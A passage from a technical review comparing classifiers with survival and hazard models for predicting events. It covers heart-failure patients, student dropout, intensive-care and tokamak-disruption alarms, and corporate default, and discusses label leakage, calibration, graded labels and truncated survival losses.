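| MITRA, discrete hazard | 0.684 | 0.158 | 6.7 |
| Cox regression | 0.695 | 0.158 | 6.7 |
| XGBoost, discrete hazard | 0.691 | 0.160 | 6.9 |
| Random survival forest | 0.692 | 0.162 | 8.0 |
| DeepHit | 0.622 | 0.200 | 12.4 |
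| MITRA, multi-class | 0.628 | 0.294 | 12.4 |

The best classifier did only slightly better than Cox regression. The leading foundation models had their largest advantage over the best conventional model in ranking units when there were fewer than 200 training units, but their Brier scores were worse at that size. With more than 700 training units, they ranked units almost no better. The better way to use a classifier depended on the program, since MITRA did better with the horizon as a feature and TabPFN with discrete hazards.

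The multi-class result can be explained by how the model was trained and used, so it is weak evidence against time-slot classifiers in general. Kim and colleagues trained this version to predict the slot in which observation of a unit ended, given a flag for whether it ended in an event. To make a forecast, they set the flag to "event", so the model estimates when events happen among units that had one. For the pumps, it would learn from the 48 failures alone and give a 21% chance of failure in quarter 1, where the true figure is 1%. This error is largest when events are rare. Time-slot models that use the likelihood for censored data avoid it. One of them, multi-task logistic regression, had an average rank of 8.3.

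Kim and colleagues also tested the censoring weights described earlier. Compared with weighting every known label equally, the censoring weights barely changed XGBoost's concordance (0.688 with them, 0.690 without) but improved its integrated Brier score from 0.160 to 0.156. They also improved the Brier score for MITRA and TabPFN. This fits the theory, since the upward bias from unweighted labels does not necessarily change how the units are ranked.

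The foundation models' probabilities also needed recalibration on held-out data. Without it, the discrete-hazard versions got worse as the number of slots increased. Small errors in the hazards can accumulate. For example, if a model overestimates every hazard by one percentage point, its survival probability is about 5% too low after five slots and 18% too low after twenty.

On six further data sets, in which features changed over time, the classifiers tended to do worse than established methods. A joint model had the best average rank (4.7), followed by a landmarked random survival forest (4.8) and MITRA with discrete hazards (5.0), but six data sets are too few to distinguish these methods reliably. The classifiers also received only the latest value and running average of each feature, while the joint model used each feature's trend.

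### Classifiers and survival models on the same patients

The most direct comparisons give a classifier and a survival model the same patients and features. *Discrete-Time Survival Analysis for Heart Failure Mortality Prediction* did this for 299 heart-failure patients, 96 of whom died. It divided follow-up into six intervals, which produced 1,215 rows of unit-period data, and tested the models on 100 random splits of the patients.

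| Model | Training data | Concordance | Brier score at 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cox regression | One row per patient | 0.709 | 0.197 |
| Regression, complementary log-log link | Unit-period | 0.711 | 0.197 |
| The same with curved effects | Unit-period | 0.733 | 0.189 |
| Random forest | Unit-period | 0.734 | 0.192 |
| Random survival forest | One row per patient | 0.732 | 0.198 |
| DeepSurv | One row per patient | 0.642 | 0.279 |

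The two regressions performed almost identically, as expected mathematically, and the two forests had almost the same concordance. Allowing curved effects for age, heart function and a kidney marker helped more than switching between the Cox and unit-period versions. The scores varied by about 0.04 from split to split, so the smaller differences in the table mean little. DeepSurv, which had only 96 deaths to learn from, had a worse Brier score than a constant forecast of 50% would normally get.

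Suresh, Severn and Ghosh (2022), in *Survival prediction models*, reached a similar conclusion with two public data sets. Some classifiers trained on unit-period data predicted better than Cox regression, and some also beat a random survival forest, but the best classifier depended on the data set. Their paper is a tutorial meant to encourage the use of these methods, so it is weaker evidence than a neutral benchmark, but it shows that unit-period classifiers can compete with survival models.

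An earlier study at an urban academic medical centre compared two classifiers (logistic regression and a random forest) with two survival models (Cox regression and a random survival forest) for predicting cardiac arrest in hospital patients. The classifiers matched or exceeded the survival models on precision and recall. Those measures test whether the models raise correct alarms, which is what the classifiers were built to do. They do not measure how well the models forecast when the arrest will happen, which was the reason for trying survival models.

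### Follow-up time as a feature

Some published classifiers for the heart-failure data include each patient's follow-up time as a feature. The heart-failure study tested predictions of death within 180 days with and without this feature. Adding it raised the area under the ROC curve from about 0.73 to nearly 1.00.

The near-perfect score follows from how the labels are made. Patients who left observation before day 180 have no label, so the test excludes them. Of the rest, everyone who died by day 180 had a follow-up time of 180 days or less, and everyone else was followed for at least 180 days. The rule "short follow-up means death" therefore classifies essentially every patient correctly without any medical information.

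The same thing would happen with the pumps. Of the 636 with a one-year label, the 48 that failed were observed for less than a year and the other 588 for the whole year. But a crew inspecting a working pump today can't know how long its record will eventually be. Survival models also use follow-up time in training, but as part of the outcome.

Less obvious features can reveal the outcome in the same way. For example, a pump that fails early has had fewer inspections, so a count of all inspections in its record hints at when it failed. The count avoids this problem only if it excludes inspections made after the forecast.

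### Weekly forecasts of student dropout

da Silva, Eicher and Longo (2026), in *A Unified Survival Benchmark for Temporal Dropout Risk Prediction in Learning Analytics*, compared 14 models on 32,593 course enrolments at the Open University, a British distance-learning institution. Students withdrew from 22.7% of them. Five models used unit-period data with one row per week and updated features such as recent online activity. The other nine made a single forecast from background information and a summary of the first four weeks.

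| Measure | Five weekly models | Models based on the first four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Brier score | 0.140–0.141 | 0.112–0.119, with one outlier at 0.150 |
| Calibration gap at week 10 | 0.089–0.098 | 0.012 for the best model, a random survival forest |
| Calibration gap at week 30 | 0.123–0.149 | 0.014 for the same forest |

The calibration gap is the average difference between predicted and observed risk across groups of students with similar forecasts. The weekly models did worse despite using more recent information. This seems to count against unit-period data, but da Silva and colleagues decline to rank the two groups of models because their inputs differ.

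There are at least two other possible explanations. The weekly models combine many hazards, so an average error of one percentage point a week would produce a gap of nine or ten points by week 10. The four-week summaries may also reveal some outcomes. A student who withdraws in week 2 can't be active in weeks 3 and 4, so unless the analyst removes such students, low activity partly reflects the withdrawal itself. A fairer test would start follow-up at the end of week 4 and give both kinds of model the same features. In the heart-failure data, where the features were the same, unit-period models did no worse.

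Comparisons within each group are more reliable, and within groups the choice of model made little difference. The integrated Brier scores of the five weekly models were within 0.0011 of one another. In four of the other models, removing the summary of early activity worsened the score by an average of 0.0083, slightly more than the gap between the best and worst of the eight models without the outlier.

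Da Silva and colleagues also gave withdrawals extra weight when training the weekly models, to balance the two labels. The integrated Brier score rose from 0.14 to between 0.44 and 0.52, and the calibration gap at week 10 to between 0.24 and 0.30. This is the distortion described earlier for rebalanced training data, compounded over many weeks.

### Few of these events are rare

Most units in these comparisons come from data sets chosen because they have enough events to analyse. The table shows the lowest share of units with an event in each comparison.

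| Comparison | Data sets | Lowest share with the event |
|---|---|---|
| Burk and colleagues | 34 | 5.5% |
| Kim and colleagues, fixed features | 54 | 5.6% |
| Kim and colleagues, changing features | 6 | 10.3% |
| Kvamme and Borgan, real data | 5 | 14% |
| da Silva and colleagues | 1 | 22.7% |
| Heart-failure study | 1 | 32% |

None of these data sets has "very rare" events as Shyalika and colleagues define them (at most 5%). In the median data set used by Burk and colleagues, about 55% of units had the event. Events are rarer per time slot, but we can still learn little from these benchmarks about a machine that fails once in a thousand years of operation.

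Simply adding data sets with rarer events would not solve the problem, because their scores would be noisy. Suppose a model's true ROC area is 0.70 and the test set has 1,000 units with known outcomes. A standard approximation gives the following uncertainty:

| Units with the event | Standard error of the measured ROC area |
|---|---|
| 500 | 0.016 |
| 100 | 0.030 |
| 10 | 0.093 |

Two models tested on the same units share much of this noise, so the difference between their scores is more precise than either score. Even so, a test with only ten events could not reliably detect a difference of 0.01, and the leading models in these benchmarks are often that close. Repeating the random splits doesn't help much, because every split draws on the same few events.

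Random splits also make the task easier than forecasting. In the dropout benchmark, every course and term in the test data also appeared in the training data. If an unusual term made many students withdraw, the models could learn this from some of those students and be tested on the others. A university forecasting next term's withdrawals has no outcomes from that term to learn from.

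## Experiments that change only the training target

Benchmarks usually compare whole models, so a better score may come from the network, its settings, its features or the quantity it learned to predict. A cleaner experiment keeps the data and the network fixed and changes only the training target, which is the label or loss the network learns from. Researchers have run such experiments on alarms for intensive-care patients and for fusion devices. The model makes a new forecast every few minutes in intensive care and every few milliseconds in a fusion device, and in both settings a warning is useful only if it leaves enough time to act.

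### Graded labels in intensive care

Most alarms for organ failure use a fixed-horizon classifier. With a 12-hour horizon, a patient who is 12 hours and 5 minutes away from circulatory failure has the label 0. Five minutes later the label is 1, although the patient's condition has probably hardly changed. Yèche, Pace and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal Label Smoothing for Early Event Prediction*, replaced this jump with a label that rises gradually as the event approaches. If r is the time left until the event, the label between h_min and h_max is

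q(r) = [exp(−γ(r − h_min)) − exp(−γ(h_max − h_min))] / [1 − exp(−γ(h_max − h_min))]

The label is 1 when the event is closer than h_min and 0 when it is further than h_max. The constant γ controls how quickly the label falls in between. In the intensive-care experiments, h_min was zero and h_max was twice the horizon. If γ were 0.1 per hour, a patient's label would be 0.08 at 18 hours before circulatory failure, 0.23 at 12 hours and 0.50 at 6 hours.

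A graded label is a weighted average of hard labels with different horizons, so the trained network estimates the same weighted average of event probabilities, with most of the weight on short horizons. This score can rank patients and trigger alarms, but it is not the probability of an event within 12 hours, and you can't build a survival curve from it. The experiments measured ranking and alarms, not calibration.

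Yèche and colleagues used two public collections of hospital records. HiRID covers more than 33,000 intensive-care admissions, and the task was to predict circulatory failure within 12 hours, with only 4.3% of time steps labeled positive. MIMIC-III covers about 40,000 stays, and the task was to predict death within 24 hours, with only 2.1% labeled positive. For each task, the researchers chose one network based on its performance with hard labels and trained it ten times with each target.

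The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve (from 0 to 100) and the share of events caught. A model catches an event if it makes at least one positive forecast within the horizon before the event. The threshold is set so that half of all positive forecasts are correct.

| Training target | Circulatory failure: precision-recall area | Circulatory failures caught | Death: precision-recall area | Deaths caught |
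|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard label | 39.1 | 82.8% | 34.5 | 69.7% |
| Several horizons at once | 39.6 | 85.2% | 34.9 | 70.3% |
| Survival loss | 39.6 | 89.1% | 34.0 | 68.8% |
| Graded label | 40.6 | 92.5% | 35.5 | 71.8% |

Of the 2,045 circulatory failures in the test data, the model trained on several horizons missed 303 on average, and the model trained on graded labels missed 152. The additional failures it caught came with an average warning of 104 minutes. The model trained with the survival loss missed about 223, so graded labels halved the number of missed failures compared with several horizons but reduced it by only about a third compared with the survival loss. For deaths, graded labels gained only 1.5 percentage points over several horizons.

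Giving more weight to the rare positive labels did not help, and neither did focal loss, which gives more weight to time steps where the model is uncertain. In both cases the best setting was no reweighting. Reweighting distorts the predicted probabilities, as described earlier, and adds no information about the patients. Yèche and colleagues suggest that focal loss also concentrates training on time steps near the 12-hour boundary, where the signal is too weak for any model to do well.

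The graded label had roughly the opposite effect, improving forecasts in the last hours before circulatory failure and making them slightly worse around the 12-hour boundary. Part of this benefit may come from training on a shorter horizon. Moving a hard label's boundary closer to the event raised the area under the precision-recall curve for circulatory failure from 39.1 to 40.1, about two thirds of the gain from the graded label. The same change did not improve forecasts of death.

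The network that forecasts several horizons at once has a separate output for each of 11 horizons between zero and twice the original one. It is closely related to the graded label. Yèche and colleagues prove that if all these outputs are equal, training on them is the same as training one output on a staircase-shaped label. In their tests, a single output trained on that label did about as well as the separate outputs.

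Changing the target made little difference for respiratory failure, where the area under the precision-recall curve was between 60.3 and 60.5 for all three targets. The researchers attribute this to the label, which depends on an unreliable estimate of how much oxygen the patient was breathing in.

### Repairing the survival loss

A hazard model should also predict whether an event will happen within 12 hours, because the hazards of the slots in that period determine its probability. Yèche, Burger and colleagues tested this in *Dynamic Survival Analysis for Early Event Prediction* (2024), using a network that gives a hazard for each future slot at every landmark. They used the same two datasets and added a third task, predicting the start of mechanical ventilation within 12 hours. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve for individual time steps. Each row below "Survival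 loss, unmodified" adds one repair to the row above it.

| Training target | Circulatory failure | Ventilation | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard label | 39.0 | 34.3 | 37.1 |
| Graded label | 40.5 | 34.9 | 37.2 |
| Survival loss, unmodified | 37.4 | 21.5 | Training failed |
| With a better starting bias | 39.2 | 31.3 | 36.2 |
| And truncated at the horizon | 40.7 | 34.5 | 37.4 |
| And with smoothed event times | 40.7 | 34.9 | 38.4 |

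The starting bias made the biggest difference. An untrained network typically gives every slot a hazard near 50%, when the true hazard may be closer to 1 in 2,000. With five-minute slots, a 50% hazard implies a 98% chance of an event within half an hour. Each landmark supplies at most one positive label but up to hundreds of negative ones, and training can become unstable before the network corrects such a large error. Yèche and colleagues instead started each slot's output at the log odds of its average label, which would be −7.6 for a hazard of 1 in 2,000. For ventilation, the survival loss had trailed the hard label by 12.8 points, and this change recovered 9.8 of them.

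The score of 21.5 therefore mostly reflects unstable training, and its 95% interval across the ten runs was plus or minus 7.5 points. In their 2022 paper, Yèche and colleagues successfully trained networks with a survival loss on both original tasks, using different settings and, for deaths, a different type of network. How much an unmodified survival loss lowers performance evidently depends a lot on such details.

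The truncated loss sums the yes/no loss for unit-period data described earlier over only the slots within the horizon, which is the same as ending follow-up 12 hours after each landmark. The model can still learn when the event is likely within those 12 hours, but nothing about later times. Truncation raised the score for ventilation by another 3.2 points, to just above the hard label's score.

Smoothed event times are the survival version of graded labels. They spread the event's probability from its actual time slot to neighbouring ones, in a bell curve whose width is proportional to the time left. In the circulatory failure task, the standard deviation was one tenth of the time left, so it was one hour for an event 10 hours away and 6 minutes for an event one hour away. The total probability of the event is still one, but its timing is less precise. Smoothing added at most one point to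 any score.

### Alarms that use the hazards

The truncated survival loss did little better than a graded label at predicting an event within 12 hours, but it also estimates how the risk is distributed over those hours. Suppose two patients each have a 40% chance of circulatory failure within 12 hours. A fixed-horizon classifier gives both the same score. A hazard model can also give their chances over shorter periods:

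| | Within 1 hour | Within 6 hours | Within 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 30% | 38% | 40% |
| Patient B | 2% | 15% | 40% |
| Weight in the alarm policy | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The alarm policy in the 2024 experiments multiplies each probability by a weight that falls with time, then raises an alarm if any product exceeds a threshold. With the invented weights in the table, patient A's largest product is 0.24 and patient B's is 0.045. A threshold of 0.1 would trigger an alarm only for patient A, who needs attention sooner.

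Yèche and colleagues measured the effect using the area under a curve that plots the share of alarms that were correct against the share of events caught.

| Model and alarm policy | Circulatory failure | Ventilation | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard label | 66.0 | 61.6 | 67.4 |
| Graded label | 76.4 | 64.7 | 68.4 |
| Survival loss, with starting bias and truncation | 75.2 | 64.2 | 70.0 |
| And with smoothed event times | 77.5 | 64.8 | 70.9 |
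| And with more weight on imminent risk | 79.5 | 66.7 | 71.3 |

The full method beat the graded label by two to three points on each task. Its lead over the hard label was much larger for circulatory failure, but the graded label alone achieved most of that gain. The new policy also had an advantage because the researchers chose its weights to maximise this same alarm score on validation data. A classifier with several horizons also gives probabilities for shorter periods, so it could use the policy too, but the experiment did not include one.

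The advantage was less consistent when false alarms had to be rare. At a threshold where 80% of alarms were correct, the model trained on the hard label caught 24.5% of circulatory failures, compared with 52.8% for the graded label and 55.3% for the full survival method. The average warning times were 22, 49 and 42 minutes, respectively. For ventilation, with 80% of alarms again correct, the model trained on the graded label caught slightly more events than the survival method (44.7% against 43.8%).

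Later intensive-care models use both ideas. *MATA-Former & SIICU* (2026) trains on graded labels for horizons of 6, 12, 24 and 48 hours. The labels follow a bell curve that never quite reaches zero. For example, a patient 12 hours before a diagnosis has a label of 0.61 for the 12-hour horizon. *A Foundation Model for Intensive Care* describes ICareFM, a network trained on 650,000 patient stays with a time-to-event objective. Both papers also change the network and the data, so their results don't isolate the target's effect.

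### Plasma disruptions in three fusion devices

A tokamak is a fusion device that confines hot plasma in a ring-shaped magnetic field. In a disruption, the plasma suddenly loses confinement, and the resulting heat and electromagnetic forces can damage the device. *Horizon-Aware Early Event Prediction for Tokamak Disruption Alarms* (Koshizuka and Yaguchi, 2026) tested the methods from intensive care on existing records from three tokamaks. Each record covers one discharge, a single run of plasma lasting up to about ten seconds.

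| Device | Discharges | Ending in disruption |
|---|---|---|
| Alcator C-Mod (United States) | 4,510 | 975 (21.6%) |
| DIII-D (United States) | 8,608 | 1,244 (14.5%) |
| EAST (China) | 14,347 | 4,508 (31.4%) |

Disruptions are rare per forecast, though not per discharge, because the models make a new forecast every 5 milliseconds. An alarm had to come at least 40 milliseconds before the disruption. An earlier benchmark set this deadline based on how long the safety system of ITER, a much larger tokamak under construction in France, needs to respond.

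The study compared seven models:

- **Whole-discharge classifier:** learns whether the discharge will end in a disruption at any time.
- **Weibull mixture and deep Cox model:** learn the full distribution of the time to disruption.
- **Truncated survival model:** learns hazards only up to a horizon, with smoothed event times and the alarm policy that favours imminent risk.
- **Hard-label network and random forest:** learn whether a disruption will happen within a fixed horizon.
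- **Graded-label network:** uses the smoothing formula from intensive care.

All except the whole-discharge classifier and the random forest used the same kind of network to summarise the measurements so far.

On DIII-D, the graded label used h_min = 40, h_max = 120 and γ = 0.025 per millisecond. At 60 milliseconds before a disruption, the label is therefore

q(60) = [exp(−0.5) − exp(−2)] / [1 − exp(−2)] = 0.54

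| Time to disruption | Hard label, 40 ms | Hard label, 120 ms | Graded label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 ms | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 60 ms | 0 | 1 | 0.54 |
| 80 ms | 0 | 1 | 0.27 |
| 100 ms | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 130 ms | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Koshizuka and Yaguchi measured how well each model ranked discharges by the 40-millisecond deadline, using the area under the precision-recall curve, which ranges from 0 to 1. They also tested alarms, setting the thresholds on separate data so that about 1% of normal discharges would trigger one. They scored the alarms by F1, the harmonic mean of the share of disruptions caught in time and the share of alarms that were correct. Late and repeated alarms counted as false.

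| Model | Ranking: C-Mod | Ranking: DIII-D | Ranking: EAST | Alarms: C-Mod | Alarms: DIII-D | Alarms: EAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-discharge classifier | 0.430 | 0.302 | 0.613 | 0.162 | 0.129 | 0.385 |
| Weibull mixture | 0.581 | 0.731 | 0.850 | 0.139 | 0.220 | 0.272 |
| Deep Cox model | 0.562 | 0.725 | 0.922 | 0.162 | 0.151 | 0.407 |
| Truncated survival model | 0.600 | 0.642 | 0.931 | 0.118 | 0.189 | 0.350 |
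| Random forest, hard label | 0.722 | 0.807 | 0.907 | 0.308 | 0.311 | 0.286 |
| Network, hard label at h_min | 0.691 | 0.686 | 0.939 | 0.197 | 0.044 | 0.479 |
| Network, graded label | 0.696 | 0.819 | 0.975 | 0.278 | 0.384 | 0.781 |

The model trained on the graded label beat both full survival models on every device and was the best model on DIII-D and EAST. On C-Mod the random forest did slightly better, but the difference was within the margin of error. The whole-discharge classifier raised its successful alarms earliest, typically more than a second ahead on DIII-D and EAST. But its target contains no timing information, and its score often rose early in normal discharges too.

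The comparison between graded and hard labels is the best controlled, because those networks differ only in the label. A hard label at h_max gave better alarms than one at h_min on all three devices, and the graded label did better than either. Compared with the hard label at h_max, the graded label raised the alarm score from 0.209 to 0.278 on C-Mod, from 0.132 to 0.384 on DIII-D and from 0.624 to 0.781 on EAST. On C-Mod it did not clearly improve the ranking, so the better alarms there probably came from where the threshold fell or from fewer late and repeated alarms.

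### Three training runs, three different answers

Koshizuka and Yaguchi trained each model three times with different random seeds, and the alarm scores varied widely. On DIII-D, the three runs with the graded label scored 0.098, 0.441 and 0.613. On EAST, the truncated survival model averaged 0.350 with a standard deviation of 0.509, which is possible only if one run scored about 0.94 and the other two scored roughly 0.12 or less. Its best run beat the graded label's average of 0.781.

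The published confidence intervals leave out variation between training runs, because they resample the test discharges and keep the trained networks fixed. On DIII-D, the graded label leads the Weibull mixture by 0.165 in the alarm score, with an interval of 0.123 to 0.209. The spread between runs implies a standard error of about 0.16, so three runs can't establish that lead. The ranking scores varied much less. The graded label's lead in those scores is 0.088, with a standard error of about 0.03, which is reasonably good evidence that it ranks discharges better at this deadline.

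Choosing the threshold was part of the problem, since each model had fewer than 1,200 discharges to choose it with. The false-alarm rates also rest on little data. The C-Mod test set contains only about seven minutes of normal operation, so the random forest's rate of 4,647 false alarms per 24 hours corresponds to about 22 false alarms in the test set.

### Why the full distribution can hurt a short-horizon alarm

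In principle, modelling the full distribution of the time to disruption loses nothing, because that distribution includes the probability of a disruption within 40 milliseconds. The worse performance must therefore come from limited data, an overly rigid model or difficulties in training.

A discharge that disrupts after two seconds has 400 landmarks, only 8 of them in the last 40 milliseconds. A full survival loss also trains the model to predict the disruption time from the other 392, when the measurements may contain hardly any sign of it. If the best forecast spreads its probability evenly over 400 slots, its log-score penalty is ln 400 = 6.0, compared with ln 8 = 2.1 if it can narrow the event down to 8 slots. Most of this extra penalty is unavoidable, so it doesn't change which forecast is best. But it can make training noisier and push the network's summary of the measurements towards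 features that help slightly in predicting distant events.

The ventilation experiment supports this explanation. When Yèche and colleagues extended the survival loss beyond the 12-hour horizon, the 12-hour forecasts got worse. Their records were also much longer than usual for survival analysis, with a median of 275 time steps in HiRID, compared with 3 and 5 in two common survival datasets.

Rigid models add another problem. The deep Cox model assumes proportional hazards, so it ranks discharges in the same order of risk for a 40-millisecond horizon as for a 300-millisecond one. It can't represent a case where one discharge is more likely to disrupt soon and another is more likely to disrupt later.

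If the mismatch between a short horizon and a long distribution is the problem, the survival models should do better at longer deadlines, and they did on two of the devices. The table shows the ranking scores for three deadlines.

| Model | DIII-D, 40 ms | DIII-D, 100 ms | DIII-D, 300 ms | EAST, 40 ms | EAST, 100 ms | EAST, 300 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull mixture | 0.731 | 0.611 | 0.436 | 0.850 | 0.743 | 0.559 |
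| Deep Cox model | 0.725 | 0.631 | 0.504 | 0.922 | 0.871 | 0.770 |
| Network, graded label | 0.819 | 0.495 | 0.315 | 0.975 | 0.934 | 0.403 |

On DIII-D, the graded label was already behind at 100 milliseconds, where its value is only 0.10. On EAST, where the labels reached back to 240 milliseconds, it was still ahead at 100 milliseconds but behind at 300. Extending the labels to 360 milliseconds didn't solve the problem, because no graded-label model scored above 0.50 at the longest deadline on any device. On EAST, an operator who needs 300 milliseconds to shut the plasma down gently would do better with the deep Cox model.

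### Truncation in hospitals and in tokamaks

Truncating the survival loss improved results on all three hospital tasks. In the tokamak study, the truncated model ranked discharges better than both full survival models on C-Mod and EAST but worse on DIII-D. Its alarm score was not better than both of theirs on any device.

Only the hospital study trained the same hazard network with and without truncation. The tokamak study compared its truncated hazard network with a Weibull mixture and a Cox model, which also differ in how they describe the event time, whether they smooth it and how they calculate the alarm score. Koshizuka and Yaguchi acknowledge that this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of truncation. The hospital result is therefore better evidence about truncation, while the tokamak result mainly shows that a truncated survival model isn't reliably better than other survival models.

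Tuning may also have affected the comparison. In the tokamak study, the graded label had 22 candidate settings, the truncated survival model 18, the Weibull mixture 8 and the deep Cox model 4. The choice among settings was based on a single training run. In the hospital study, the bias probably went the other way, because the survival models had to use network settings chosen for the hard label.

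Changing the network could affect results as much as changing the target. The shared tokamak network has one part that summarises the whole discharge so far and another that processes the last 50 milliseconds directly. With graded labels, removing the second part raised the alarm score on EAST from 0.781 to 0.941 but lowered it on DIII-D from 0.384 to 0.066.

### When a discharge ends normally

The models also treat a normal ending differently. The Weibull mixture and the deep Cox model treat it as censoring, so they estimate when the plasma would disrupt if the discharge continued. The truncated survival model and the fixed-horizon models treat it as a final outcome that rules out a disruption, much like a competing risk. For example, if a discharge is 20 milliseconds from its planned end, a fixed-horizon model is trained on the label "no disruption within 40 milliseconds", while a full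 survival model is trained only on the fact that none happened in the next 20.

The tests count only disruptions that actually happened, which favours the fixed-horizon models. The effect on the labels is probably small with a 40-millisecond horizon, since it applies to only the last eight time steps of each normal discharge, compared with the last 72 for a 360-millisecond horizon. Koshizuka and Yaguchi did not train the same model both ways, so the size of the effect is unknown.

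The hospital experiments have a similar problem. Their fixed-horizon labels count a patient who leaves without an event as event-free, while the ordinary survival loss treats that patient as censored. The version with smoothed event times also counts such patients as event-free, giving them a hazard label of zero in every slot up to the horizon, including slots after they left. Some of its small gain may come from this change in labeling.

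## Company default and armed conflict in historical records

Economists and political scientists have only the historical record to learn from, whereas a fusion laboratory can run more discharges to collect more data. Economists have tried classifiers, hazard models and point processes on overlapping records of American companies. Political scientists similarly moved from plain yes/no models to survival models of war and coups.

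### From one snapshot to one row per year

Edward Altman's Z-score (1968) combined several financial ratios, including the market value of a company's shares divided by its debt, into one number that separated failed companies from survivors. Altman used one set of accounts from each of 33 bankrupt and 33 surviving manufacturers, so half his sample had failed. *Multiperiod Corporate Default Prediction* (Duan, Sun and Wang, 2010) used a much larger record, in which between 0.3% and 3.2% of listed American companies defaulted each year. The paper points out that scores like Altman's can rank companies but do not give a probability of default.

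Shumway (2001), in *Forecasting Bankruptcy More Accurately*, objected to using only one year of accounts per company. The analyst typically takes a failed company's accounts from just before it failed and a survivor's accounts from some other year, often the last one on record. The choice of year therefore depends on the outcome, and the data omit the earlier years in which the failed company was at risk but survived. Shumway argues that this makes the estimated probabilities biased and inconsistent, so adding more companies does not remove the error.

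Suppose 1,000 companies start in the same year, and 1% of those still operating fail each year for ten years, so about 96 fail in total. An analyst could use one snapshot of each company, taken in the year it failed or in year 10 if it survived, or one row for each year it was at risk.

| | One snapshot per company | One row per company per year |
|---|---|---|
| Rows | 1,000 | about 9,560 |
| Overall failure rate | 9.6% | 1.0% |
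| Failure rate in years 1 to 9 | 100% | 1.0% |
| Failure rate in year 10 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

In the snapshots, every company younger than ten has failed, because the survivors appear only at age ten. A classifier trained on them would predict that young companies will fail, although age does not affect the risk of failure. Using a patient's follow-up time as a feature creates the same leak. Few analysts would make such an obvious error with age, but company size and interest rates also drift over time and can cause some of the same distortion.

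To fix this, Shumway fitted a logistic regression to one row per company per year, which is the discrete hazard model described earlier for the pumps. About half of the accounting ratios used in earlier models were no longer statistically significant in this model. Company size, past share returns and share-price volatility were strong predictors. A model combining accounting ratios with these market measures gave more accurate out-of-sample forecasts than the alternatives. Since this combined model used new features as well as a new data layout, we can't attribute its advantage to the hazard model alone.

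### Forecasting beyond next year

Shumway's model needs next year's accounts to forecast the year after. Duffie, Saita and Wang (2007), in *Multi-period corporate default prediction with stochastic covariates*, solved this problem by modelling how the features change, much as a joint model does for a patient's test results. Their main feature is the distance to default, roughly the number of standard deviations of asset growth by which a company's assets exceed its debts. A company whose distance to default is one unit smaller has about three times the default rate, other things equal. The other features are the company's share return over the past year, the stock market's return and the short-term interest rate.

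In the path model, each company's distance to default tends to drift back towards its own long-run target. In January 2001 the photocopier maker Xerox had a distance of 0.95 and an estimated target of 4.4, so the model gave it a high hazard of default at first and a lower one in later years, provided it survived. The target's standard error was 1.4, which made the later part of the forecast quite uncertain.

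The record covers 2,770 industrial companies from 1980 to 2004, with 392,404 company-months and 497 defaults. Mergers and acquisitions removed another 872 companies, so Duffie and colleagues treated other exits as competing risks. They fitted the model to data up to the end of 1992 and tested it on later years using the accuracy ratio, which is twice the area under the ROC curve minus one. The ratio averaged 88% for defaults within one year and 70% for defaults within five, equivalent to ROC areas of 0.94 and 0.85. They cite a ratio of 65% for Moody's credit ratings, though over a shorter period. Their model did no better than chance at predicting mergers.

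The path model had no clear advantage at one year. Duffie and colleagues report that a 2005 model by Beaver, McNichols and Rhie, using only accounting ratios, placed 80.3% of the next year's defaulters in the fifth of companies it ranked riskiest. Adding stock-market data raised this to 88.1%, and letting the coefficients change over time raised it to 92%. The path model also reached about 92%, but on different companies and years. At this horizon, better features and updated coefficients seem to matter more than modeling how the predictors will change.

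Duan and colleagues instead forecast defaults at longer horizons by fitting separate coefficients for each lead time from 0 to 35 months. For a 12-month lead, they take every company-month in the record, keep the companies still present 12 months later, and label whether each defaults in the following month. They use only features known on the forecast date, so they don't need to model future features. They model other exits the same way and call the resulting rates forward intensities. This is a form of landmarking with one-month slots.

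Their 2011 draft covers 12,225 companies from 1991 to 2010, with more than a million company-months and 945 defaults. They refitted the model every month from January 2001, using only earlier data, and got accuracy ratios of 92% at a one-month horizon, 82% at one year and 70% at three years.

They also compared the two methods on 3,000 randomly chosen non-financial companies, using the same four kinds of feature. The table shows accuracy ratios for 2001–2010. "Hindsight" means the whole record was available for fitting, and "forecast" means fitting stopped in January 2001.

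| Horizon | Path model, hindsight | Path model, forecast | Forward intensities, hindsight | Forward intensities, forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 91.0% | 91.2% | 91.0% | 91.2% |
| 12 months | 87.7% | 81.8% | 85.0% | 85.5% |
| 24 months | 83.5% | 69.1% | 78.7% | 78.6% |
| 36 months | 79.4% | 62.2% | 73.8% | 74.3% |

The two methods are identical at one month because there is no future path to model. At longer horizons, the path model fits past data better but forecasts less accurately. Duan and colleagues blame overfitting, which is plausible because the path model had more than 6,000 parameters, including targets for individual companies, while the forward-intensity model used 360 for a three-year forecast. They ran the competing method themselves, on a single random sample, so the size of the gap is less certain than its direction. None of these tests included boosted trees or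 neural networks.

Accuracy ratios measure ranking, not calibration. The forward intensities predicted close to the actual number of defaults at one and three months, but were less accurate at longer horizons. The out-of-sample predictions differed most from the in-sample fit during the collapse of internet companies and the 2008–09 financial crisis, when a bank would most have needed accurate forecasts.

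The investment bank Lehman Brothers' estimated probability of default within a year rose from 0.2% in September 2005 to 6.6% in June 2008, three months before it failed. Even so, about 14 out of 15 companies with a 6.6% forecast should survive the year. Duan and colleagues chose this example because Lehman failed, so it can't show how often similar warnings were false.

### Why defaults cluster

Suppose a bank has 100 loans, each with a 5% chance of default. If defaults are independent, the chance of 15 or more is about 1 in 7,000. Now suppose there is a 20% chance of a recession, and each loan's default risk is 13% in a recession and 3% otherwise. Each loan still has a 5% chance of default overall, but the chance of 15 or more defaults is now about 6%. Forecasts for individual borrowers are therefore not enough to work out how much capital the bank needs.

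In *Multiperiod Corporate Default Prediction with the Partially-Conditioned Forward Intensity*, Duan and Fulop (2012) note that forward intensities leave out correlation between companies' default rates beyond the first period. Forward intensities use only today's values, while the path model can simulate a future in which interest rates change for all companies at once. Duan and Fulop address this by making the forward intensities depend on future values of shared variables, which brings back some of the modelling that the method was designed to avoid.

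The simplest explanation for clusters of defaults is that companies are exposed to the same interest rates and stock market. They may also share a risk that nobody has measured, such as a widespread accounting problem. Economists call this frailty. The third possibility is contagion, in which one company's default directly harms its lenders, suppliers or customers.

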